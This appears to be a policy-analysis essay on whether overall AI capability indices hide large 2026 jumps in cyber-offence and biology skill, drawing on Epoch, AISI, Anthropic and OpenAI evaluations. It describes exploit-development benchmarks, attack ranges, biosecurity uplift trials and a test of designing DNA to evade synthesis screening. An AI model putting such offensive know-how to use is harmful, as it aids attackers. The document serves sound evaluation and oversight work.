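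Companies have also released models with names that suggest a cyber speciality, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. The names do not show whether a company gave the model extra security training or just relaxed its refusals for approved users. Epoch AI includes a separate result for GPT-5.5-Cyber on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known software flaws, but either change could raise the score. CyberGym is also a poor test of differences in skill, since Epoch suspects it is close to saturation.

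A fair comparison would need three versions of the same model: the ordinary release, a copy with its refusals removed, and the cyber version. A gap between the first two would show the effect of the safeguards. Any further gap between the copy without refusals and the cyber version would show a difference in skill, if all three had the same tools and computing budget. Wallace and colleagues made this kind of comparison with gpt-oss. Without such a comparison, a cyber product is weak evidence that its developer has raised hacking skill alone.

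Developers may have little reason to neglect a model's other skills while they improve its cyber skills. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on all six of their domains at once, it did about as well in each as a model trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. A company can therefore add security tasks to its usual training mixture without giving up progress elsewhere. A dangerous jump is still possible, because cyber skills could rise much faster than the rest if the others have already had years of training and security tasks are new to the mixture. Beren worries that companies might start to compete on cyberattack benchmarks as they have on coding ones.

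### Where Mythos Preview's cyber skill came from

Claude Mythos Preview's cyber score was about seven months ahead of trend, but Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attribute the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the same improvements made the model better at fixing software flaws. Pachocki similarly attributes OpenAI's cyber gains to better pre-training.

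Anthropic's account fits the breadth of Mythos Preview's gains. The *System Card* (2026) describes the model as substantially beyond earlier Claude models in software engineering, reasoning, computer use, office work and help with research. The account also fits the results for gpt-oss, whose cyber performance was limited mainly by poor general skills. If gpt-oss had managed its time and tools better, it would have avoided many of its failures without any practice in security.

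Beren thinks direct training is the more likely explanation. On this view, Mythos Preview is probably much larger than its predecessors, but size usually brings broad, modest improvement, while sharp gains in particular areas come from reinforcement learning on chosen tasks. Mythos Preview's results seemed to fit this pattern, with huge gains in cyber, substantial gains in software engineering and smaller ones in most other areas. Anthropic already had the software for training coding agents and had been testing its models' cyber skills for years as part of its safety work, so turning those tests into training tasks would have been fairly easy. This explanation is close to Burnham's contingent world, in which each ability takes separate work.

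Beren calls this argument highly speculative and claims no inside information, so Anthropic's statement deserves more weight. The pattern of gains doesn't show whether training targeted cyber skills either, because broad progress that makes each step of a long attack slightly more reliable, as in the 32-step example, could sharply raise cyber capability without targeted training.

Still, outsiders cannot check Anthropic's statement. A company can truthfully say that it did not set out to teach a model to attack software even if some training tasks involved finding and repairing security flaws. The system card describes the training only in general terms, as a mixture of public, private and synthetic data followed by substantial post-training. Anthropic could show how much security-related tasks contribute to cyber skill by training two copies of the same base model, one with those tasks and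 one without, and publishing the difference in their cyber scores.

Beren's account can also be tested. If the training tasks matter more than the size of the model, existing open models should be able to reach similar cyber skill with the right practice, probably by April 2027. If one did so while its general abilities barely changed, that would be strong evidence that cyber skill can rise largely on its own. If models succeeded only after also becoming much better at coding and reasoning, Anthropic's explanation would look stronger.

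The case for separate step limits rests on whether a hazardous skill can rise much more than the overall score. Deliberate training can cause that, and so can general progress, so the case does not depend on Beren being right. The cause affects how much warning testers get. A developer that trains a model on cyberattacks knows in advance which skill to watch, and a regulator could require it to disclose the plan. If dangerous skills can also appear without anyone aiming for them, developers will have to test every hazardous domain after each broad improvement, even those that played no part in the training.

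## What the cyber results of 2026 show

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because of the model's hacking skill, the company gave it only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix flaws in important software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Mythos Preview is the best-known possible example of a small overall gain hiding a large gain in cyber. To qualify, it would have to be far ahead in cyber and close to normal in most other areas. People dispute both points, partly because they tested different versions of the model and compared it with different predecessors.

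### How large the cyber step was

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a Cyber ECI and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released two weeks later, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the gap between the two models is uncertain, but both intervals lie entirely ahead of the trend.

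Much of the lead comes from newer or harder tests, such as ExploitGym and SCONE-Bench. ExploitGym tests whether a model can use each of 898 real flaws in the Linux kernel, a browser's JavaScript engine and other programs to run its own code. SCONE-Bench is Anthropic's set of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). Mythos Preview exploited every contract that Anthropic tested.

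Anthropic found a similar jump with flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a formal test from 50 groups of crashes, and Mythos Preview, given five attempts at each, succeeded very reliably. Nearly all of its successes used the same two flaws, so the 250 attempts were far from independent. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the model still did better than its predecessors. It could exploit four distinct flaws in total, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which normally keeps an attack from spreading to the rest of the computer.

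Some early doubts about the model arose because people confused two versions of it. Several testers had an early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through development, while the Glasswing partners received a stronger version in April. Epoch found that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber. The trend predicted a score of about GPT-5.5's level for late July and about the April version's level for early November. The two versions were therefore three or four months of cyber progress apart, but they had the same name, so a step limit that counted only named releases would not have applied to the difference between them.

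### The case that the cyber step was ordinary

The blog post *How good is Mythos?*, from May 2026, reached a very different estimate. For each cyber test with enough data, it fitted a trend to the best scores before Mythos Preview and estimated how many months ahead of that trend the model was. The pooled estimate was 0.75 months, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months. GPT-5.5's estimated lead was slightly larger, at 1.36 months.

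Two benchmarks support this view. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, both close to the trend line. On CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark, Mythos Preview was almost exactly on the trend line. According to the post, CyberGym is the better evidence because it has enough earlier scores to make a lead of several months unlikely.

However, both benchmarks are poor tests of a jump in attacking skill. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's tasks have descriptions too vague for a model to identify the right flaw, and it suspects that the highest achievable score is below the 95% this implies. If no model can score much above 85%, a trend line that heads towards 100% will make a very strong model look ordinary. CTI-REALM tests defence by having the model read threat reports and write detection rules. Microsoft's score also came from the early version.

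*How good is Mythos?* also used the UK government's results for the early version, and it came out before ExploitBench and ExploitGym could show differences between the strongest models. Epoch's later estimate is therefore a better guide to exploit development. The older tests still give good reason to doubt that every cyber skill improved equally.

### Why finding flaws is harder to judge

An attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it. The evidence for a jump in finding flaws is much weaker, because no benchmark that tests this skill on source code is still hard enough to separate the best models.

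Epoch AI counted the serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations that had used Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that by June the count had reached about 1,500, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before the model's release.

But Project Glasswing also included up to $100 million in credits for the model. If companies had spent that much searching with an older model, they might have found many of the same flaws. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large program.

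The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked data-transfer software project, had already run several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws. It could also mean that the earlier tools had left few flaws to find, in which case curl is a poor test for differences between models.

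The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports a more direct comparison of models by the security company XBOW. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. It was weaker at judging which findings mattered in practice. XBOW also found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results at a lower cost.

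In November 2026 OpenAI limited a model called GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing. Without a count for an earlier model on the same budget, that figure does not show how much the new model improved.

Mythos Preview probably made a large gain in building exploits and a smaller or uncertain gain in finding flaws. A single cyber score could hide this difference.

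### What the UK government's tests add

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on cyber ranges and capture-the-flag tasks. Each capture-the-flag task tests a particular skill, such as taking apart a program to see how it works.

In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the early version solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. The early version also completed The Last Ones, AISI's range for a 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI thinks the attack would take a person about 20 hours. Opus 4.6 never completed it, but *How good is Mythos?* notes that its best attempt reached 28 steps.

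The April version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance alone could easily produce that gap. The April version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that the recent gains extended beyond one family of models. That makes it less likely that the jump came from something specific to Anthropic's training, though two companies could have started training their models on the same skill at about the same time.

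AISI also measures a time horizon for cyber, like METR's for software but based on tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives three stages:

- In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is a 2.8-fold rise per year.
- In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or a 5.9-fold rise per year.
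- Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends. AISI could not say whether they belonged to a new, faster one.

For comparison, AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for general software tasks had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. So until February, cyber capability was not improving faster than general software capability. Adding Mythos Preview shortens METR's doubling time only slightly, to 4 months, but the model far exceeded AISI's cyber trend. This is some evidence that the model's cyber skill rose more than its general software skill.

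These figures can't show how much more. The longest task in the cyber suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with 100 million on the ranges. Once a model succeeds at every long task, the suite can show that its horizon is long but can't measure its length.

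### Whether the overall step was small

Anthropic's figures suggest that the model's overall gain was also large. They come from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic fitted the AECI to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. It then plotted its best models' scores over time and fitted one straight line up to a chosen break and another after it. It divided the later slope by the earlier one, so a ratio of 1 would mean steady progress.

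Anthropic placed the break in the trend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and found that progress was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast after the break as before it. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. At 67.4 points a year, the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would bring as much progress as more than eight months at the earlier rate.

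The 4.3 ratio is fragile because Mythos Preview is the only model after the break. The model's score is also uncertain because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it. Anthropic warns that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower the score.

A simpler comparison gives a smaller jump. Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend. That put it about five months ahead, which means Anthropic had made roughly seven months of progress in two months. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, scored only about one point above the trend.

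That contrast suggests size explains part of the jump. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Mythos Preview is larger than the Opus models, so it should gain from its size as well as from newer methods. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research rather than AI assistance, though it says it cannot publish the details. Its staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimates that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, because research also depends on computing power.

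### Replies from Naam and Marcus

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's trend but not the industry's. He converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale and compared them with those of other companies. Mowshowitz describes Naam as saying that Claude models had consistently been well behind OpenAI's and that Mythos Preview moved Anthropic slightly ahead. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed that the analysis was meaningful.

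Epoch AI's published scores partly support Naam. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 144.4 and GPT-5, released two days later, scored 150.0. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same day, scored 156.2. Anthropic had closed most of the gap before Mythos Preview, so catching up can explain only part of that model's jump.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies' claims, said that Mythos Preview was "tuned to particular things, not a giant advance towards general intelligence". If he is right, an overall index would understate the model's abilities in the areas it was tuned for.

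Mythos's results outside cyber are uneven, but they do not look like those of a model that specialises in cyber. *How good is Mythos?* put it about three months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming, although it may have memorised some of the answers. It scored 56.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, compared with a previous best of 46.4%, and was a little over a month ahead of trend. It was on trend at operating a computer, and GPT-5.5 Pro beat it at finding obscure information on the web.

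### Comparing the cyber and overall leads

A direct comparison would need a general ECI for the April version, Mythos Preview, but Epoch's general scores from September 2026 don't include one. *How good is Mythos?* estimated it with Epoch's public code and the benchmark results Anthropic had published. The estimate was 160.4 with Epoch's choice of benchmarks and 161.5 after replacing a flawed programming test and adding some other benchmarks. The table shows these estimates beside the cyber ones.

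| Source and measure | Compared with | Estimated lead | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cyber | All companies | 7 months | 3 to 13 |
| *How good is Mythos?*, cyber | All companies | 0.75 months | 90th percentile 2.6 |
| *How good is Mythos?*, overall, Epoch's benchmarks | All companies | 1 month | −1 to 3.7 |
| *How good is Mythos?*, overall, revised benchmarks | All companies | 2 months | 0.3 to 4.5 |
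| *How good is Mythos?*, from Anthropic's index | Anthropic only | 5 to 7 months | Not given |

People can reach very different conclusions depending on which rows they compare. Comparing Epoch's cyber estimate with the overall estimates for all companies suggests that a small average gain hid a large jump in cyber. Comparing Epoch's cyber estimate with Anthropic's index suggests a large jump in nearly every domain. The two kinds of estimate in *How good is Mythos?* suggest that there was no large jump.

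Of these, the fairest comparison is between Epoch's cyber estimate and the overall estimates for all companies, because both measure Mythos Preview against the whole industry. They differ by about five or six months, although their uncertainty ranges overlap a little. The post also notes that it dates Mythos Preview from its announcement but other models from their public release, which exaggerates the lead. That would inflate both leads by the same number of months, so it does not explain the difference between them.

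Comparing a new model with the whole industry makes sense for misuse, because attackers can use any company's models, and a new one adds little danger if a rival already sells something as good. It makes less sense for the risk that a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend, because lessons from GPT-5.4 may not apply to Claude. For that risk, the more relevant comparison is with Anthropic's own previous model. Mowshowitz also prefers to compare Claude models with each other because, he argues, Mythos Preview would share the weaknesses that had lowered earlier Claude models' scores on the index.

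Mythos Preview made a large overall gain over Opus 4.6, but its cyber gain was probably much larger. If its overall score was between 160.4 and 161.5, it gained 5.4 to 6.5 points in two months. Epoch's frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so this is about five months of ordinary progress. If Opus 4.6 was on the cyber trend, the cyber gain was equal to about nine months of progress on that trend.

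A five-point limit on overall gains would have held Mythos Preview back for more tests. It would also have held back Opus 4.6, which scored 5.01 points above Opus 4.5, but a slight change to either score in Epoch's next refit could have put that gain under the limit. The limit would have given testers no reason to examine exploit development more closely in one model than in the other.

### OpenAI's models before GPT-6

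GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a less famous OpenAI model, may be a better example of a hidden jump. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Over the same period, Epoch's general score for OpenAI's standard model barely changed, from 150.0 for GPT-5 to 149.6 for GPT-5.1.

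GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has no score in Epoch's table and may have been stronger overall than GPT-5.1, which is a separate version. But even GPT-5.2, released in December, scored only 153.3. In the cyber tests, the odds of success rose 8.6-fold. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, an increase that large would require a gain of about ten ECI points, three times the overall gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2.

The evidence comes from one company's test of one skill, and the scoring may exaggerate the change. OpenAI counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. By this measure, a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would solve a challenge 46% of the time, and a model with a 10% chance would solve it 72% of the time. Still, a step limit on the general score would probably have let this model through without further review.

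### From High to Critical

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as its first model at the High level in cyber. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. The general ECI rose from 156.2 to 167 in the seven months between the two designations.

These labels are a poor measure of how much cyber capability increased. OpenAI applied the first label as a precaution, so GPT-5.3-Codex may still have been below the High threshold. The overall gain was not small either. OpenAI gained almost 11 points in seven months, compared with about 8 at Epoch's usual rate.

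Most of the increase came at the end. GPT-5.4 scored 156.5, GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, so each new model added a little over 2 points. GPT-6 Astra then added about 6 in less than two months, enough to exceed a 5-point limit on overall gain.

The cyber gains in that last step were also large. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Goryachev, 2026) reports a rise from 78.5% to 100% on ExploitBench, so that test can't measure further progress.

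Gains like these do not prove that AI improved faster in cyber than in other domains. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a rise of 6 ECI points multiplies the odds of success by about 3.5. In FrontierCyber, the odds rose 2.4-fold on medium challenges and 3.1-fold on hard ones, which broad progress might produce on a steep test. The easy challenges are the only exception, because their odds rose more than tenfold.

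### A test the institute expected to last

After Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's cyber ranges, the institute spent five months building a harder one called Zero Energy. It simulates a company with strong security controls, and nobody planted a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

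GPT-5.6 Sol failed the simulation every time. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12. AISI knew in detail what earlier models could do but still misjudged how long the test would last.

The result has several weaknesses as evidence of real-world danger. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no security team to notice and respond to an attack. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start, although the models had no login details. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the tests did not show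 that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

Zero Energy also shows why a success rate can be a poor measure of the gain from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100%. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, but took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker with a fixed budget could attempt more than twice as many attacks with the newer model.

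### Whether overall scores predict whole attacks

CyScenarioBench, a benchmark by the security company Irregular, allows a more direct check because several companies have reported comparable results on it. Like AISI's ranges, it tests whole attacks. If cyber skill simply follows overall capability, a model's general ECI should predict its score on this benchmark.

The predictions in the table use Epoch's formula. A curve through the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra has a slope of 0.21, almost the same as ARC-AGI's. The calculation assumes an ECI of 161 for Mythos Preview. For its successor, Claude Mythos 5, the calculation uses the score of Claude Fable 5, which differs from Mythos 5 mainly in its safeguards.

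| Model | General ECI | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 152.6 | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | Sets the curve | 16.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 161 (estimate) | 29% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 29% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 162.5 (Fable 5's score) | 35% | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | Sets the curve | 59% |

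Scores on this test track overall capability very closely. Mythos Preview is no better at cyberattacks than its overall capability would suggest, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which has nearly the same overall score, does nearly as well. This is the best evidence in the cyber results for using a single overall measure.

The evidence is limited because it covers only seven models and two of the ECI values are stand-ins. A one-point error in Mythos Preview's estimated ECI would change its predicted score by about four percentage points. The curve also overestimates the scores of the two weakest models.

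The result is still compatible with a large improvement in exploit development. If weaker planning or persistence limited Mythos Preview's performance in whole attacks, much better exploits would have raised its score only a little. Those exploits could still be dangerous if a human expert supplied the missing skills.

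## What the biology results show

No biology result from 2026 is as striking as the jump in exploit development. Models scored higher on written tests and gave biologists more help with planning, but in a randomized trial, beginners doing the physical work showed no clear benefit. The models' biological skill seems to have risen about as fast as the overall index, or a little more slowly.

That answer is tentative, because a jump in biology could easily have gone unnoticed. The filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues showed that biology capability does not have to follow the overall index. Researchers also measure three things: what a model knows, how much it helps people plan, and whether those people succeed in a laboratory.

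### Written tests of laboratory knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025, measures the knowledge virologists use when an experiment fails. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next (TakeoverBench, *Biological weapons development*). The answers are hard to find on the web. Virologists answering questions in their own areas of expertise scored 22.1%, while the best model in the original study scored 43.8% (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*).

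The table adds scores for later Claude models, mostly from Anthropic, which updated its version of the test in 2026 to suit newer models.

| Who took the test | Earlier version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 22.1% | – |
| Best model in the 2025 study | 43.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |
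| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 58% |

Similar gains in overall capability came with very different gains in virology. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the ECI rose by five points and the VCT score hardly changed. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the ECI rose by an estimated 5.4 to 6.5 points and the VCT score rose by nine.

It is hard to say whether nine points is a lot, because Epoch gives no slope for the VCT. The odds of a correct answer rose 1.44-fold, which in Epoch's formula equals about 1.7 ECI points if the VCT is as steep as ARC-AGI, or 4.6 if it is as shallow as WeirdML. Virology improved much less than the overall index in that step if the first figure is right, and only slightly less if the second is.

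Since Mythos Preview, scores have stayed between 55% and 59%. Models may have stopped improving at this kind of problem, or they may be near the highest possible score. The experts' scores don't help to estimate that maximum, because the models passed them long ago.

Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by three points on the earlier version of the VCT and lost by four on the updated one. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, but they are as large as any gap between its recent models, so the VCT cannot reliably rank those models or measure how far apart they are. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes Opus 5 as weaker on biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. The VCT does not consistently show that weakness.

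Anthropic's other automated tests have similar problems. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and 0.91 on them, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic plans to drop another test, which asks models to design DNA that gets past the safety checks of gene-synthesis companies, because it doubts that a good score means the design would work.

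### Help with planning

A model may know a great deal without making its users more capable. To test the effect on users more directly, Anthropic gives biologists a model and has experts grade their work.

In a trial with Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, to write a full laboratory protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the work. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, but could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

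Protocols written with Mythos Preview had about a third fewer critical failures than those written with Opus 4.6, but none was complete. A protocol with four critical failures is no more usable than one with seven, although an expert would have less to correct. The five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote by itself averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the biologists seem to have added little.

In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Graders found no plan that both benefited a lot from the model and was likely to succeed. They judged the results to be similar to those from earlier models, so the two trials gave different impressions of how much the model had improved.

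Anthropic also asks specialists to rate how much a model helps them, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading expert). In April, Mythos Preview received a median rating of 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. In September, biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 the same median, and those who had also tried Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 equal or lower. Yet Mythos 5.1 led on most of Anthropic's life sciences benchmarks. Because the scale has only five ratings, a model could improve for a long time without moving from 2 to 3.

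The panels are small too. Two of the three chemistry experts who tried Mythos 5.1 found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic added a harmless exercise in which five teams had 16 hours to plan how to defend a crop against an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, and two of the teams had plant-disease specialists. Graders could not reliably tell those two teams from the other three, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The model apparently made up for much of the missing expertise, though the specialists noticed technical problems it had overlooked.

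The results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, show a larger gain. According to the system card, quoted by Mowshowitz, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, 79% more than the 8.4 days estimated for Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored higher than 3 out of 10 on feasibility.

These two results are compatible because a better model can search more papers and run more analyses, which makes its report take longer to reproduce but doesn't make the central idea more workable. According to the card, Mythos 5.2 is very good at literature review and computational analysis, but it overestimates how new its ideas are and misjudges which technical details matter.

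The number of days also depends on the task. The teams using Mythos 5.2 worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare-earth metals instead of crop disease. A harder scenario could increase the estimate even if Mythos 5.2 were no better than the previous model.

### Which danger thresholds the models have reached

Anthropic uses these results to judge its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

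- A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached an earlier policy's equivalent of CB-1, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. It has since treated several models, including Mythos 5.1, as having reached CB-1, though it says nobody can be fully confident about this. It has concluded that Mythos Preview, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 fall short of CB-2.

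The definition of CB-2 changed between April and September 2026, so a regulator comparing the verdicts from those months would need to know that they are based on different tests. In April, CB-2 meant significant help for expert-backed teams seeking weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this definition already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make such teams more productive. By September, the company had adopted the current definition, which covers models that can stand in for a world-leading specialist.

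*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. It objects that the judgement depends on a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risk. It also questions whether a test of RNA sequence design drew out the model's full ability. It estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model might have scored higher with more compute.

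Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but asks what result would have changed it. His question also matters for step limits, because all of Anthropic's measured progress in biology from May 2025 to November 2026 took place between CB-1 and CB-2, so the thresholds alone do not show whether that progress came in small steps or large ones.

### Success in a physical laboratory

Even a perfect plan can fail in the laboratory, where cells die, samples become contaminated, and a beginner may not notice that anything has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work by randomly assigning 153 of them to do tasks that resemble parts of a virology workflow, with or without language models from mid-2025.

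Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the workflow, which was the main outcome, compared with 5 of the 76 without AI (6.6%). Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval around that estimate was wide and included no benefit. Chan and colleagues note that the people with AI did get modestly further.

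The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. If AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time.

The estimated gain on single tasks could also compound over a whole project. If all three tasks in a project must succeed and AI makes each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the project becomes about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The main result shows no such increase, but too few people finished to rule one out.

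Chan and colleagues describe other studies with differing conclusions. In a 2026 study, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biosecurity tasks done entirely on a computer. According to another analysis, the laboratory trial understates the danger because people exaggerate how hard practical skills are to acquire. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly, since the studies tested different tasks.

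A trial with novices working by hand would not reveal two other possible gains from AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. In three experiments, a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA using instructions that an OpenAI model had written.

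### Why the measures disagree about the same step

The same scaling step can look large on a written test and show no visible effect in a laboratory trial. Suppose, for example, that a project succeeds only if someone writes a workable plan and then carries it out.

| Measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions answered correctly | 50% | 75% |
| People who write a workable plan | 20% | 30% |
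| Workable plans that people carry out successfully | 10% | 10% |
| People who complete the project | 2% | 3% |

With the newer model, the odds of a correct answer on the written test are three times those with the older model, and success in the planning exercise is 1.5 times as likely. In a laboratory trial with 76 people per group, about 1.5 people would succeed with the older model and 2.3 with the newer one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A regulator could call the improvement large, moderate or negligible, depending on which result it used.

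The written test can also understate a gain. Suppose the newer model knows no more than the old one but is much better at guiding a beginner through the hands-on work, perhaps by watching through a camera. If people then carried out 30% of workable plans instead of 10%, the share who complete the project would rise from 2% to 6%, but the written test score would not change. The VCT would be a poor warning of such a change, because each question tells the model that there is a problem to solve, whereas a beginner at the bench has to notice the problem first.

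### Why laboratory evidence arrives late

Researchers cannot run a new trial for every new model, because each trial requires them to recruit people, train them in safety and do slow laboratory work. Hong and colleagues published their results about eight months after the models they tested were current, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

The highest ECI rose from 150 in August 2025 to 156 when the trial came out in February 2026, and to 167 by September. If a regulator had allowed a gain of five ECI points between full tests, the best models would have exceeded that limit before the results appeared and gained more than three times that limit by September.

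Planning exercises are quicker, but they also lag behind model releases. Anthropic's human trials of Mythos Preview took so long that it ran them on an earlier snapshot of the model and used automated tests to check that the released version was about as capable in biology. That check can fail if scores on the automated tests are already near the maximum or if the tests don't measure the skill that changed. In cyber, the early and released versions of the same model were three or four months of progress apart.

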